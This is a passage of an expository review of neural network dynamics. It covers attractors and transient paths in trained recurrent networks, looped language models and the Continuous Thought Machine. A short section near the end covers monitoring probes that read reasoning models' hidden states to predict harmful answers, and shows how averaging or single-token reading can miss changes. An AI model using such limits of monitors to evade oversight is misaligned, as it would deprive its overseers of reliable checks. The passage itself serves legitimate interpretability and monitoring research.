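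A network can be accurate at the trained delay whether it holds a state or follows a well-timed path. To tell these apart in an artificial network, a researcher can withhold the next input and let the activity continue. A held state will stay where it is, a limit cycle will repeat, and a path through a slow region will eventually leave it.

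## What makes a trained network rely on transients instead?

Ordinary training often produces a held state even when a changing one would work. Researchers have tested two ways to change this, and Qian and Pehlevan have tried both. One is to penalise the usual solution and see what the network learns instead. The other is to change what the network has to keep small, such as its weights or the amount of its activity.

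### How training narrows the choice

Part of the preference for simple solutions comes from the training method. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 networks to remember a direction, the task that produced a ring of stable states in the earlier work by Driscoll and colleagues. The size of the random starting weights varied widely across the networks. Those with large starting weights were chaotic before training, and in one example the activity spread over about 40 dimensions. Training quickly damped the chaos, and the networks typically ended with a ring of fixed points whatever their starting weights.

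The same weights act at every moment of every trial, so correcting an error at one moment also changes the activity at others. For the networks in this study, the effect on another moment is proportional to

u·u′ + r·r′

where u and u′ are the inputs at the two moments and r and r′ are the units' outputs. A training step can therefore change the dynamics only in combinations that the inputs and the current activity already supply. These had about seven effective dimensions even at the largest starting weights. Hazelden and colleagues conclude that the structure of the network restricts what it learns, over and above the demands of the task. This explains why the learned activity has few dimensions. It doesn't by itself explain why the activity stops, because a rotation in a plane has few dimensions too.

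A simpler network shows how a persistent pattern can grow. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) analysed networks that must output a slowly leaking running total of a noisy signal. If all the weights start small, the input and readout weights first align with each other. The recurrent weights then grow along that shared direction, and one eigenvalue rises away from the rest until the pattern decays at the required rate. The result is a slightly leaky line attractor. If the weights start large, the network can instead learn the task while its recurrent dynamics barely change.

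In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained thousands of networks on a working-memory task and found that they used four different mechanisms. A common one kept memories on slow, attracting surfaces, where different units became active at different stages of the delay.

### Penalising the usual solution

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a more forceful way to get varied solutions. The researchers train a reference network of 128 units in the ordinary way, then train a second network on the same task with an added penalty. The penalty is larger when a linear formula can reconstruct the reference network's activity more accurately from the second network's. They also train a third network, which they penalise for resembling either of the first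 two.

The penalty measures how well the new activity predicts the old. If it measured the reverse, the second network could keep a copy of the old solution and avoid the penalty by adding large, irrelevant activity. The penalty also ignores the part of the activity that the readout uses, because two networks with the same output must share that part.

The researchers used three tasks and trained 40 ordinary networks on each for comparison. The first was the earlier task of keeping a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a context cue selected. The ordinary networks again learned line attractors, one for each context, but the penalised networks oscillated. The penalised networks had unstable fixed points but did not use them, at least directly, to hold the total. In the first penalised network, activity occupied the same region of state space in both contexts but followed paths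 of different shapes. A linear decoder identified the context accurately in ordinary networks, but only a nonlinear decoder matched that accuracy in the penalised networks.

On the second task, the three-bit flip-flop, one penalised network had no stable point for any of the eight memories. The other had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but all eight were unstable. Both networks produced slightly imperfect outputs. They also did not need to hold a memory for long, since during training each input received a new pulse every ten steps on average, or about two time constants.

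In the third task, the network had to remember an angle. The ordinary networks all formed the familiar ring, and the direction in state space that encoded the angle stayed the same through the delay. In the first penalised network, the activity and the encoding direction rotated together during the delay, while the paths for different angles kept their order. The delay varied from 2 to 16 time constants during training, so variable timing does not guarantee a constant state, though it makes one more likely.

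Under the conditions they had met in training, the ordinary networks usually performed better. Some penalised networks did better in harder tests:

| Task | Where a penalised network did better | Where penalised networks did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | moderately better in strong noise | usually worse under training conditions |
| Flip-flop | moderately better in strong noise | slightly imperfect outputs |
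| Remembered angle | clearly better with strong noise and a long memory period | clearly worse with short memory periods |

These comparisons involve only two penalised networks per task, and the second one never outperformed the ordinary networks at remembering an angle. In that test, the stimulus and memory periods had a fixed total length, so a longer memory period meant a shorter noisy stimulus. The rotating network may have been better at estimating the angle from a brief stimulus, at remembering it, or at both.

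The study shows that gradient descent can find solutions without the usual stable states when a penalty pushes it away from them. But a brain presumably has no penalty for resembling another network, so Qian and Pehlevan (2026) asked which more natural pressures would favour transients.

### Small weights favour one persistent pattern

They returned to the delayed-recall task described earlier, in which a linear network has to reproduce the size of an input pulse after a delay T, here measured in time constants. The network obeys

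dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t), y = c·x

where b holds the input weights and c the readout weights, and c has length 1.

Suppose first that the network should keep its weights small. As the single-unit example showed, a recurrent weight that cancels the leak can be much smaller than an input weight large enough for the signal to remain detectable despite the leak. In a network of many units, the remaining choice is how to distribute the recurrent weights.

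Let α² be the sum of the squared recurrent weights. A matrix of this size can stretch a pattern of activity by a factor of at most α, so by the time of the readout the pulse is at most e^((α−1)T) times its starting size. To reach this limit, the network has to put all its recurrent weight into one pattern that feeds back onto itself. The input has to arrive in that pattern, and the readout has to use it too. Any weight that supports a second pattern is wasted. The squared recurrent and input weights then add up to

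α² + e^(2T(1−α))

For a delay of five time constants, this quantity falls from 22,000 at α = 0 (the single-unit example) to 3.5 at α = 0.9, and to 2 as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the leak is exactly cancelled, and above that the activity grows without limit. Whenever the delay is longer than one time constant, the stable solution that minimizes this quantity has α just below 1, which makes the network almost a line attractor. A stable network could also have larger weights and amplify its activity for a while, but Qian and Pehlevan prove that this never gives a lower value.

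Gradient descent from small starting weights moves toward the same solution but overshoots it when the delay is longer than two time constants. With T = 5, it would end at an eigenvalue of about 1.15, so the stored value would grow during the delay and keep growing after the readout. Qian and Pehlevan had to cap the eigenvalue at 1 to get a persistent memory.

### Low activity favours a late surge

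Now suppose the network is penalized for its activity but not for its weights. Qian and Pehlevan measure this penalty by squaring the length of the state at each moment after a pulse of size 1 and summing over all time.

A single pattern that decays at rate a must start at e^(aT) to reach 1 at the readout after a delay T. Its activity cost is e^(2aT)/(2a), which is lowest at a = 1/(2T), where it equals eT, or about 2.72T. For a delay of five, the minimum is 13.6. Adding units doesn't lower this minimum as long as the network is normal, meaning that its patterns don't drive one another. In an example from Qian and Pehlevan, a network with oscillations at many frequencies has an activity cost of eT at any size.

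Most of this activity is unnecessary because the output matters only at one moment. The network would need less activity overall if it kept activity tiny during the delay, let it surge just before the readout and then removed it quickly. A stable network can do this with an amplifying chain, the mechanism described earlier for fading memory. Each unit decays fast, at rate a, and drives the next with strength k, which is larger than a. The input can be very small because every link magnifies it. Only the last unit, which the readout uses, becomes highly active, so its brief surge accounts for nearly all the activity.

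A longer chain makes the surge narrower. If the input enters only at the first of N units, the cost falls roughly as 1/√N. If every unit receives a suitable positive or negative input, the cost falls faster, to about πT/N when a = N/T and the amplification is very strong. With 100 units and a delay of five, this is about 0.16, compared with 13.6 for the decaying pattern. The gap is partly due to counting activity after the readout. But even counting only the delay, holding a steady value of 1 would have a cost of 5, about 30 times that of the chain.

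The cost in a linear network of N units is at least T/N, which is 0.05 in this example. A readout's efficiency is the inverse of its lowest possible cost. For N readouts at right angles to one another, the efficiencies summed over all readouts and all possible delays equal exactly N. Efficiency cannot rise as the delay gets longer, so the combined efficiency at delay T is at most N/T. A single readout's efficiency therefore can't exceed N/T, so its cost is at least T/N.

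The oscillating network can also approach this limit if its activity is stretched strongly along the readout direction. The oscillations then cancel for most of the delay and add up at the readout, and the cost is about 2.3T/N. The stretched network is no longer normal, and like the chain it depends on many patterns working together.

The reduction in activity requires very large weights. In the chain of 100 units, each unit needs a self-connection of −19 to decay fast enough and a connection of more than 20 to the next unit. The squared recurrent weights add up to more than 75,000, compared with less than 1 for the single decaying pattern. With penalties on both weights and activity, the best chain has an intermediate length. Qian and Pehlevan estimate that the penalty on weights has to become 16 times smaller relative to the penalty on activity for the best length to double.

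### A quiet network is sensitive to noise

The task also makes a network with little activity sensitive to small disturbances. At any moment of the delay, each unit has an activity and a sensitivity, which is how much a small nudge to that unit now would change the output at the readout. The sum of each unit's activity times its sensitivity equals the output the network will produce. For a pulse of size 1, this sum has to be 1 throughout the delay. If the activity vector has a length of 0.1, the sensitivity vector must therefore have a length of at least 10.

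Adding this up over the delay gives the trade-off

E_x E_q ≥ T²

where E_x is the activity cost and E_q is the squared length of the sensitivity vector, added up over time. E_q also sets the noise in the output. If every unit receives random noise with variance σ² per unit of time, the variance of the output is at most σ²E_q.

For a delay of five, the product of activity cost and noise sensitivity has to be at least 25. The single decaying pattern has an activity cost of 13.6 and a noise sensitivity of 5. A chain with an activity cost of 0.16 must have a noise sensitivity of about 160 or more. With σ² = 0.01, the standard deviation of the output noise is at most 0.22 for the single pattern and at least 1.26 for the chain, which is larger than the signal of 1. Real chains are much more sensitive to noise than this minimum, because their sensitivity grows exponentially with their length.

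Qian and Pehlevan then also penalised noise sensitivity. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and almost no constraint on the weights, the best networks came close to the limit. Their activity stayed at about 0.32 during the delay, for an output of 1, instead of vanishing as before. This is a compromise between the constant activity of an attractor and the near-zero activity of the chain.

The trade-off does not contradict the earlier finding that amplification improves memory in noisy networks. That finding concerned the ratio of signal to noise, which amplification can improve by raising the signal more than the noise. Qian and Pehlevan fix the size of the output, so only the absolute amount of noise matters.

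Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, optimised linear networks for signal-to-noise ratio with a penalty on activity. The resulting networks combined chains and rotations, and had a higher signal-to-noise ratio and less activity than attractor networks. This is possible because an attractor need not be at the limit. The decaying pattern above has a product of 68, above the minimum of 25, so another network could have both less activity and less noise.

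During optimisation, their two-unit networks also first formed an approximate line attractor, then a one-way link between two patterns, and finally a rotation. Training on squared error produced almost the same sequence. An analyst who stopped at the first stage would have reported an attractor. However, the journal *eLife*, in its published assessment of the study, called the evidence incomplete because the networks were linear and the comparisons with other models were limited.

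### When stable fixed points disappear

A linear network can't have several separate stable points, so it can't form the kind of memory that Hopfield described. Qian and Pehlevan therefore trained nonlinear networks of 80 tanh units. Each network received one of two stimuli, 1 or −1, and had to reproduce it throughout a short window after a delay. They kept the task the same and varied only how strongly training penalized large weights relative to high activity.

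When training penalized weights heavily, the networks stored the two stimuli at two stable fixed points, as trained networks usually do. When the relative penalty on weights fell below a critical value, those fixed points disappeared. The networks then followed timed paths, with a burst of activity in the readout window, and their recurrent weights used many more dimensions. Across the networks, noise sensitivity was again roughly inversely related to activity.

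This is the most direct evidence that the training objective can determine whether a network uses an attractor or a transient, because the task and the type of network stayed the same. But the response window always came at the same time, and variable timing, as noted earlier, favours a held state.

### Large activity and influential activity

In a network that keeps its activity low, the most visible activity may not be what controls the output. Small activity can have a large effect, as in the earlier two-unit chain, and the mismatch between the activity's size and its effect can be much greater in a long chain.

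For example, suppose that at some moment two patterns each contribute half of the coming output. The first has an activity of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, and the second has an activity of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 50. The first has 2,500 times the squared activity of the second, so an analyst who kept only the directions with the most variance would discard the second pattern and lose half of the signal.

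Qian and Pehlevan found this separation in their optimised linear networks. As the penalty on activity increased, the recurrent weights used more dimensions, while the activity appeared to have only a few. Networks that hold a value in one persistent pattern don't show this mismatch, since the same pattern carries most of the variance and drives the output. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised noise sensitivity, the extra dimensions became visible in the activity again.

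The separation resembles the one described earlier in mouse premotor cortex. *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding* reports that signals about the coming choice grow there as they pass through a sequence of directions in state space. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, fitted a recurrent network to the average activity of 7,884 neurons from this area. They then pushed the network's activity in different directions during the delay before a left or right lick.

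Pushes along the direction that best separated the two choices mostly faded, especially early in the delay. Pushes along a few other directions, each accounting for only 1–4% of the variance, could reverse the choice. Perturbing only the 20 to 30 model neurons most aligned with one of these directions could also reverse the choice. If no signal to respond was given, the activity still settled into one of two attractors, one for each choice.

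Qian and Pehlevan asked whether a network would develop this arrangement without being fitted to all those neurons. They trained networks of 128 units to match only the average activity along the choice direction in the mouse recordings, up to just after the signal to respond. They varied the amount of noise and how heavily training penalized weights relative to activity, and trained 20 networks for each combination.

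They then checked how well the networks predicted the rest of the response, which they had left out of training. When training penalized activity heavily, the output decayed too quickly. When it penalized weights heavily, the output did not decay. An intermediate setting gave the best prediction, and at this setting, pushing activity along low-variance directions could reverse the choice. Noise during training was also necessary, because without it the networks lost the choice when the signal to respond came late or not at all.

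In the model, a moderate penalty on activity, together with noise, is enough to produce several features of the recordings. This doesn't show that the mouse's brain minimises these penalties. The researchers found the best balance by trying a range of values, and other pressures might lead to the same arrangement.

### What an attractor in a trained network is evidence of

Given these results, finding attractors in a network trained on an animal's task is weaker evidence for attractors in the animal than researchers often assume. Small starting weights and penalties on large weights are normal in training, and both favour persistent patterns. Training many networks the same way doesn't remove this bias, because they all share it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* cites work by Pagan and colleagues on context-dependent decisions, in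 which a large population of trained networks covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data.

The attractors are real features of the networks that have them, not artefacts, and the fly's heading circuit has one even though no engineer trained it. In the task with two noisy signals, the ordinary networks also resembled animal recordings more closely in one respect, since a linear decoder can recover the task's variables from both. A better test of the inference is to vary the training pressures and see whether the attractor survives. If it appears whether the strongest pressure is on weights, activity or noise, the task probably requires it. The training procedure is a likely explanation if the attractor appears only when training heavily penalises weights.

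So far, researchers have run this test only on small networks and simple tasks. The optimised linear networks had 30 or 50 units and remembered one number. A network that has to remember several items in order might face different trade-offs, because the items can interfere with each other. The penalty on total activity is also a simplification, because the penalty for real neurons may depend on how far their activity departs from a preferred level.

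The 2026 study also calculates which solutions are best but doesn't explain how a brain would learn them. Letting every connection slowly weaken is a simple local rule that keeps weights small, but no comparable rule is known for building a long amplifying chain. A brain under pressure to save energy might therefore still end up with a persistent pattern because it is easier to learn.

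## Do models that loop their layers settle, and does the motion matter?

Most of the trained networks described so far were small and fully recurrent. Language models are far larger, and their standard design, the transformer, has no feedback within a single pass. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. Some newer models send the vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so we can ask whether their activity settles.

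### Layers, loops and tokens

Time in a looped language model can be counted in layers, as a token's vector changes; in loops, as the whole set of vectors changes; or in tokens, as the text grows. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats layers and tokens as dynamical systems and points out where the comparison is weak.

From layer to layer, the vectors x follow

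x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

This resembles the discrete-time rule of a recurrent network, except that every layer has its own weights, as the subscript on f indicates. Layer 6 may therefore change a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged. The process also stops after a fixed number of layers, usually between 6 and about 100, so ideas about long-run behaviour don't carry over directly.

The weights stay the same from token to token, but the state is the entire text so far, which gets longer at every step and so can never return to an earlier value. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and several researchers have analysed this repetition as an attractor. Farid notes that the description can apply only to the most recent tokens.

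Loops have neither problem. The same block of layers acts again and again on a state of the same size while the text x stays constant:

z(r+1) = F(z(r); x)

This is a recurrent network with constant input, so a fixed point has its usual meaning, and the Jacobian of F shows whether it is stable.

### Answers defined as an equilibrium

Some models define their output as a fixed point. In a deep equilibrium model, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, the output is the state z* that satisfies z* = F(z*; x). A computer can find z* by looping or with a faster equation solver. If both methods reach the same fixed point, the output is the same, so the path to it doesn't matter.

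Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that training can also ignore most of the path. In the one-variable loop z(r+1) = 0.5z(r) + θ, where θ is a trainable weight, z settles at z* = 2θ, so a small increase in θ raises the endpoint by twice as much. Of this factor of 2, the last loop contributes 1, the loop before it 0.5, the one before that 0.25, and so on. The last four loops contribute 1.875, or 94% of the total. In a large model, powers of the Jacobian replace the powers of 0.5, and the contribution of early loops fades in the same way if the fixed point is stable. Ignoring the early loops isn't valid until training has produced a stable fixed point, so equilibrium models usually start with ordinary training through the loops.

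Several puzzle-solving models follow the same idea. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) describes the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops looping when its state stops changing, and Equilibrium Reasoners, whose stable points are meant to correspond to valid solutions.

Most looped language models have no such requirement. They run a set number of loops and use whatever state they have reached. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, uses 32 loops, and Ouro uses four. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only two loops and applies each layer twice in a row instead of repeating the whole stack. So few repetitions leave little opportunity to settle. Huang and colleagues describe the field as divided over whether looped models should learn fixed points.

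### Three models settle and one drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 256 school maths problems. Besides Huginn and Ouro, they used Parcae, which its makers designed for stable looping, and a version of Meta's Llama that other researchers had converted to loop its middle layers. They ran each model for 128 loops, far more than in training, and measured how far the state at each loop was from the final state. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama converged quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

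The size of Ouro's individual steps would have been misleading, because they also became small. Steps can keep shrinking without the state ever settling. If the nth loop moves the state by 1/n in a constant direction, the 100th step is only 0.01, but the next hundred steps still move the state by about 0.69. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that the steps shrink in four sizes of Parcae and in Huginn. This agrees with Blayney and colleagues' result but would be weaker evidence on its own.

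A looped model that has settled is still moving within each loop. Suppose the block has two layers and one variable. Layer 1 moves z halfway towards 1, and layer 2 moves it halfway towards −1:

layer 1: z → (z + 1)/2

layer 2: z → (z − 1)/2

One full loop turns z into (z − 1)/4, which has a stable fixed point at −⅓. From there, layer 1 moves the state to ⅓ and layer 2 moves it back to −⅓, so the state looks constant when measured once per loop even though it changes after every layer. It never settles at 1 or −1, the values it would approach if one of the layers were repeated alone.

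Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole block has a fixed point, the state after each layer also repeats from loop to loop, though it usually differs from layer to layer. The attention patterns then repeat too. In the converted Llama and Parcae, the way attention spreads over earlier tokens changes across a single loop much as it does across the full depth of a comparable unlooped model, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.81. The correlation was weaker in Ouro, at 0.47, and slightly negative in Huginn. A settled block can therefore still carry out a series of different operations.

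Once the path of network activity repeats exactly, further loops can't improve the answer. In Huginn, a linear decoder's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose during the transient, for about ten loops, and then levelled off.

Other kinds of long-run motion seem to be rare. Huginn's developers had noticed tokens whose states circled or slid steadily in one direction instead of settling. When Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the maths test set, only about 0.02% did either. A long opening prompt describing the model's personality raised the figure to 0.14%. Blayney's team chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but such motion remained rare under other settings.

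Tokens that settle do so after different numbers of loops. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text was only weakly related to how many loops it needed.

### Why the loop needs its input again

Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, unlike Ouro, add the original input to the state again at every loop, a step called input injection.

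A network that settles to the same state from every starting point retains no information about where it started, as with a reservoir that has the echo state property. A looped model that settled this way would lose the text if the text entered only through the starting state. Injection, which adds the input at every pass through the loop, prevents this. For example, the loop z → 0.5z takes every starting value to zero, while z → 0.5z + e, where e is the input, settles at 2e. The endpoint then depends on the input and not on the starting state, which in Huginn is random. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) gives the same reason for injection in deep equilibrium models.

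A loop without injection can keep its input by carrying the old state forward undiminished and adding changes to it. But then nothing pulls the state back after a disturbance. Blayney and colleagues write the general update as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R(x(t), e)

where R contains the nonlinear part. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so its largest eigenvalue is exactly 1, on the boundary of stability. In three trained models with injection, the largest eigenvalue of A was between 0.45 and 0.52 in size. Parcae builds the limit into its design. In the form that Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*, adopt from it, each entry of the state is first multiplied by a learned factor that is always between 0 and 1. These limits cover only the linear part, and R could still make the loop unstable.

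Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained 12-layer models. None was stable without injection, but most designs reached a fixed point with it. The design that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, stayed unstable even with injection. This arrangement is therefore a likely reason for Ouro's drift, along with the missing injection.

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of stability, so Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models in which a single number ρ replaced A. They trained with at most 16 loops and tested with up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range, while with ρ = 0.25 both stayed steady. This is good evidence that stability makes extra loops safe. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether it also makes a model better at reasoning.

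### Can the endpoint stand in for the path?

A method for saving memory indirectly tests whether the path matters. When a transformer processes a new token, attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from every earlier token. In a looped model, each loop normally reads the vectors that the earlier tokens produced in the same loop, so the model has to store a separate set for each loop. With the memory-saving method, the model keeps only the set from the final loop and reads it in every loop, which replaces each earlier token's path with its endpoint.

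Huang and colleagues report that the replacement barely changes Huginn's accuracy on maths problems but makes Ouro's collapse. In their own 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained with a fixed number of loops, the replacement cut accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%. The intermediate states of earlier tokens clearly matter in models that don't settle. But each loop reads only the earlier tokens' states from the same loop, so the result suggests a time-varying code and doesn't show that anything reads the order of the states.

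The training procedure helps determine whether activity settles, as it did in the small networks with fixed and variable delays. Leng and colleagues trained one model with a random number of loops, averaging eight, and another with exactly eight. The model trained with random counts settled to a fixed point, so it could keep only the final set of keys and values without losing accuracy. It also predicted text slightly better, with an error of 0.8468 bits per byte, against 0.8487 for the fixed count and 0.8716 without looping. But in Huang and colleagues' models, training at a single depth gave better predictions at that depth, so it is unclear whether learning to settle makes predictions worse.

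Whether a looped model settles depends on how it is trained as well as on the number of loops. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. When training calculated corrections through all five loops, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25%. When it calculated them through only the last two, a shortcut meant to save computation, the models settled and perplexity rose by at most 2%.

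In models that can stop early, the intermediate states serve as draft answers. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separate the trajectory from the readout that picks one state from it. Many such models have a learned gate that decides when to stop. During training, the gate also sets the weight of each loop's error, so it changes the trajectory as well as choosing from it. In a modular arithmetic task, Popescu and colleagues instead gave each loop's error a fixed weight and, after training, stopped the model once its confidence was high enough. In several settings this rule matched or beat the learned gates. With either method, the readout uses a single state and discards the earlier ones.

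*RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does use its own path, because each looped layer can attend to the states it produced in earlier loops. On a set of maths questions, the model reached 56.9% accuracy with an average of two loops, 2.2 percentage points above the best result from a fixed number of loops with the same amount of computation. But the model also varied the number of loops from question to question, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the path.

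### An oscillation that helps early and delays later

Park and Rusch tested the role of motion more directly by changing it. They studied two models that solve Sudoku, FPRM and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), near fixed points that correspond to correct solutions. As FPRM approaches such a point, its state jumps from one side of it to the other at almost every step. HRM's state spirals in, turning about four degrees at a time.

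In both models this oscillation fades more slowly than the rest of the activity. It can therefore hold everything else up, as a two-variable example shows:

u(t+1) = −0.95u(t)

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + u(t)

Here u is the oscillation and e is the rest of the state. On its own, e would halve at every step and fall from 1 to below 0.001 in ten steps. If u also starts at 1, it keeps pushing e back and forth, and e takes about 128 steps to fall below 0.001 and stay there. Park and Rusch prove that activity driven in this way by a slow oscillation decays at the same rate as the oscillation.

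To check this in the trained models, they took a state close to the solution and kept the oscillating part at full size, halved it or removed it. They left the rest of the state alone and let the model continue with its ordinary updates. The effects closely matched predictions from the Jacobian. Without the slow oscillation, FPRM settled in 162 layer evaluations instead of 218 and gave the same answer, while HRM settled in 672 instead of 768.

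The oscillation seems to help before the answer has stabilised. In another experiment, Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every FPRM update from a chosen step onward. Accuracy didn't change if they started after the answer had stabilised, but it fell by 5.9 percentage points if they started earlier. Removing the same amount of movement in a direction that didn't oscillate lowered it by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance.

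Measuring what happens to the answer when the motion is smaller shows that FPRM's early zigzags contribute to the answer, while the late ones only delay settling. A plot of the path would not show this difference because the zigzags would look similar in both periods.

The evidence for the early role is only moderate, though. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy is 0.6 to 13.1 points, which overlaps with the interval for the control. Park and Rusch also estimated the early direction from recent updates, so it may not match the direction of the slow oscillation near the solution. And the experiment changes which states the model visits, so it shows that the motion affects the answer but not that the order of states carries information.

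Damping the oscillation can do harm, so Park and Rusch designed a model in which one kind of motion cannot affect the answer. Each token's state is a list of complex numbers. Multiplying the list by e^(iφ) rotates every number by the same angle φ, and the readout does not depend on that angle. The state can keep rotating after the answer is final, so the model stops when nothing except the angle is changing. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Of the answers it stopped on, 0.1% were wrong, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. It failed to stop within the limit on 2% of puzzles, while FPRM always stopped.

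### The Continuous Thought Machine

The looped models above produce their final output from a single state, but Darlow and colleagues designed the Continuous Thought Machine (2025) to use the whole history of its activity. It converts an image into a fixed set of features. A recurrent network then runs for 50 steps, called ticks, and uses attention to select features at each tick. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) analysed the released version, which has 4,096 units and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

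The readout uses pairs of units. For units i and j, the machine keeps a running average of the product of their activities:

S_ij(t) = (1/t) Σ z_i(τ) z_j(τ)

where the sum runs over all ticks τ up to t. The average is high if the two units tend to be active together. It contains information that the average state does not. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same average as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the product averages 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

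Like the leaky reader described earlier, this readout can detect order only if its memory fades. Without fading, the same products add up to the same total in any order. The machine can learn a fading rate for each pair, but in the version Hannagan studied, these rates are so low that almost nothing fades over 50 ticks, so the readout encodes the accumulated total and not the order.

Hannagan confirmed this by feeding the recorded states into the memory in random order, which left the final accuracy at 72%. But a different order during the run itself could have led to different states, because the memory also guides attention and each state depends on the previous one.

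The readout needs a spread of different states, not just the last one. When Hannagan froze the state after the fourth tick and let the memory keep accumulating copies of it, final accuracy fell from 73% to 28%, although the machine's confidence rose. Freezing the state after tick 10 or 20 left accuracy at only 2% or 3%. But training never exposed the readout to a memory filled with copies of one state, so the failure doesn't show that later states add new information about the image.

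### A fixed point that keeps moving

At each tick, Hannagan froze the memory, the image features and the recent history, then applied the update repeatedly to see where the state would go. The state converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. It reached the same point in all 3,456 further runs from other starting states, so there was no sign of separate attractors for different answers.

In the running machine, the memory changes at every tick and the fixed point moves with it. The state was on average 41.4 units from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one, so it follows the moving point one tick behind. A simple calculation gives similar distances. It assumes that each update shrinks the distance to the fixed point to 15% of its value, as the typical largest eigenvalue suggests, and that the point then moves 37 units, the median Hannagan measured, along a straight line. The state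 would then be about 6.5 units from the old point and 43.5 from the new one.

The machine thus has a strong attractor at every tick but never settles during its 50 ticks. The fixed points are calculated for the update with the memory held constant. Because the memory is still changing, they are not resting states of the whole machine.

The updates are also strongly non-normal. Their eigenvalues imply rapid decay, but a typical update can stretch a small disturbance 3.2-fold in the most sensitive direction. Hannagan identifies the structure as balanced amplification, the mechanism described earlier for circuits of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Its role in the machine is unclear. Two smaller versions, trained on simpler images, followed a moving fixed point in the same way with little or no stretching.

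Most of the motion depends little on the particular image. The average path over all images accounts for 77% of the fixed point's squared movement per tick. Even the attention sequence is largely generic, since replacing each image's sequence with another image's reduced accuracy only from 72% to 68%.

The state carries information about the image's class almost immediately. In a test with 50 classes, where chance accuracy is 2%, a linear decoder identified the class from the state with 79% accuracy at the first tick, and its accuracy peaked at about 86% by the sixth. Much of this information came from the fixed image features, since decoding from their average alone gave 75%. The machine's own readout improved for longer, rising from 73% at the first tick to about 92% at the thirteenth and staying there.

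Images of different classes follow nearly the same path, displaced slightly to one side or another. Only 0.5% of the variance in these displacements lies in the plane of the shared path's two leading directions, so a plot of the path in that plane would hide almost all the differences between classes.

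## How should the activity of a trained model be read?

Probes, averages, fixed-point searches and comparisons between networks can all mislead when activity keeps changing. Ordinary language models pose a further problem because much of the information they can use lies outside their latest state.

### Probes, averages and moving codes

A probe fitted at one moment can fail at the next if the code has changed. Cross-temporal decoding is hard to apply to long texts because two answers rarely reach the same stage at the same word. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained probes on the models' internal vectors, or hidden states, to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random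 harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%.

Probes that read only the last token scored 72.0% on average, while probes that took the highest value of each feature over the whole text scored 92.5%. The output of a single-token probe changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's representation of harm may change from token to token, but signs of harm could also appear in a constant pattern at just a few tokens. Fitting probes to separate stages of the reasoning and testing each on the other stages would help distinguish these explanations.

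Averaging across tokens erases their order, as it did for the paths A, B, C and B, A, C, and so does taking the maximum. Each new token also changes the average less as the text grows. After 1,000 tokens, a new one contributes only about a thousandth of the average, so a late change of plan barely affects it. A running maximum can still jump, but it never falls, so it keeps traces of a harmful idea that came up in the model's reasoning and was rejected.

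A fair comparison between two moments also needs the same runs at both, because shorter runs may end before the later moment. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, fitted probes at successive points in a model's answers to 1,500 maths problems, to predict whether each answer would be correct. The probes seemed to get worse as the reasoning went on, but the model had finished most of the easy problems early, and only 566 answers were still running at 512 tokens. Among problems of similar difficulty, the probes' accuracy hardly changed.

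### Fixed points that the network never visits

A search for fixed points can return states that play no part in the computation. In polar coordinates, take the rule

dr/dt = r(1 − r²), dφ/dt = 1

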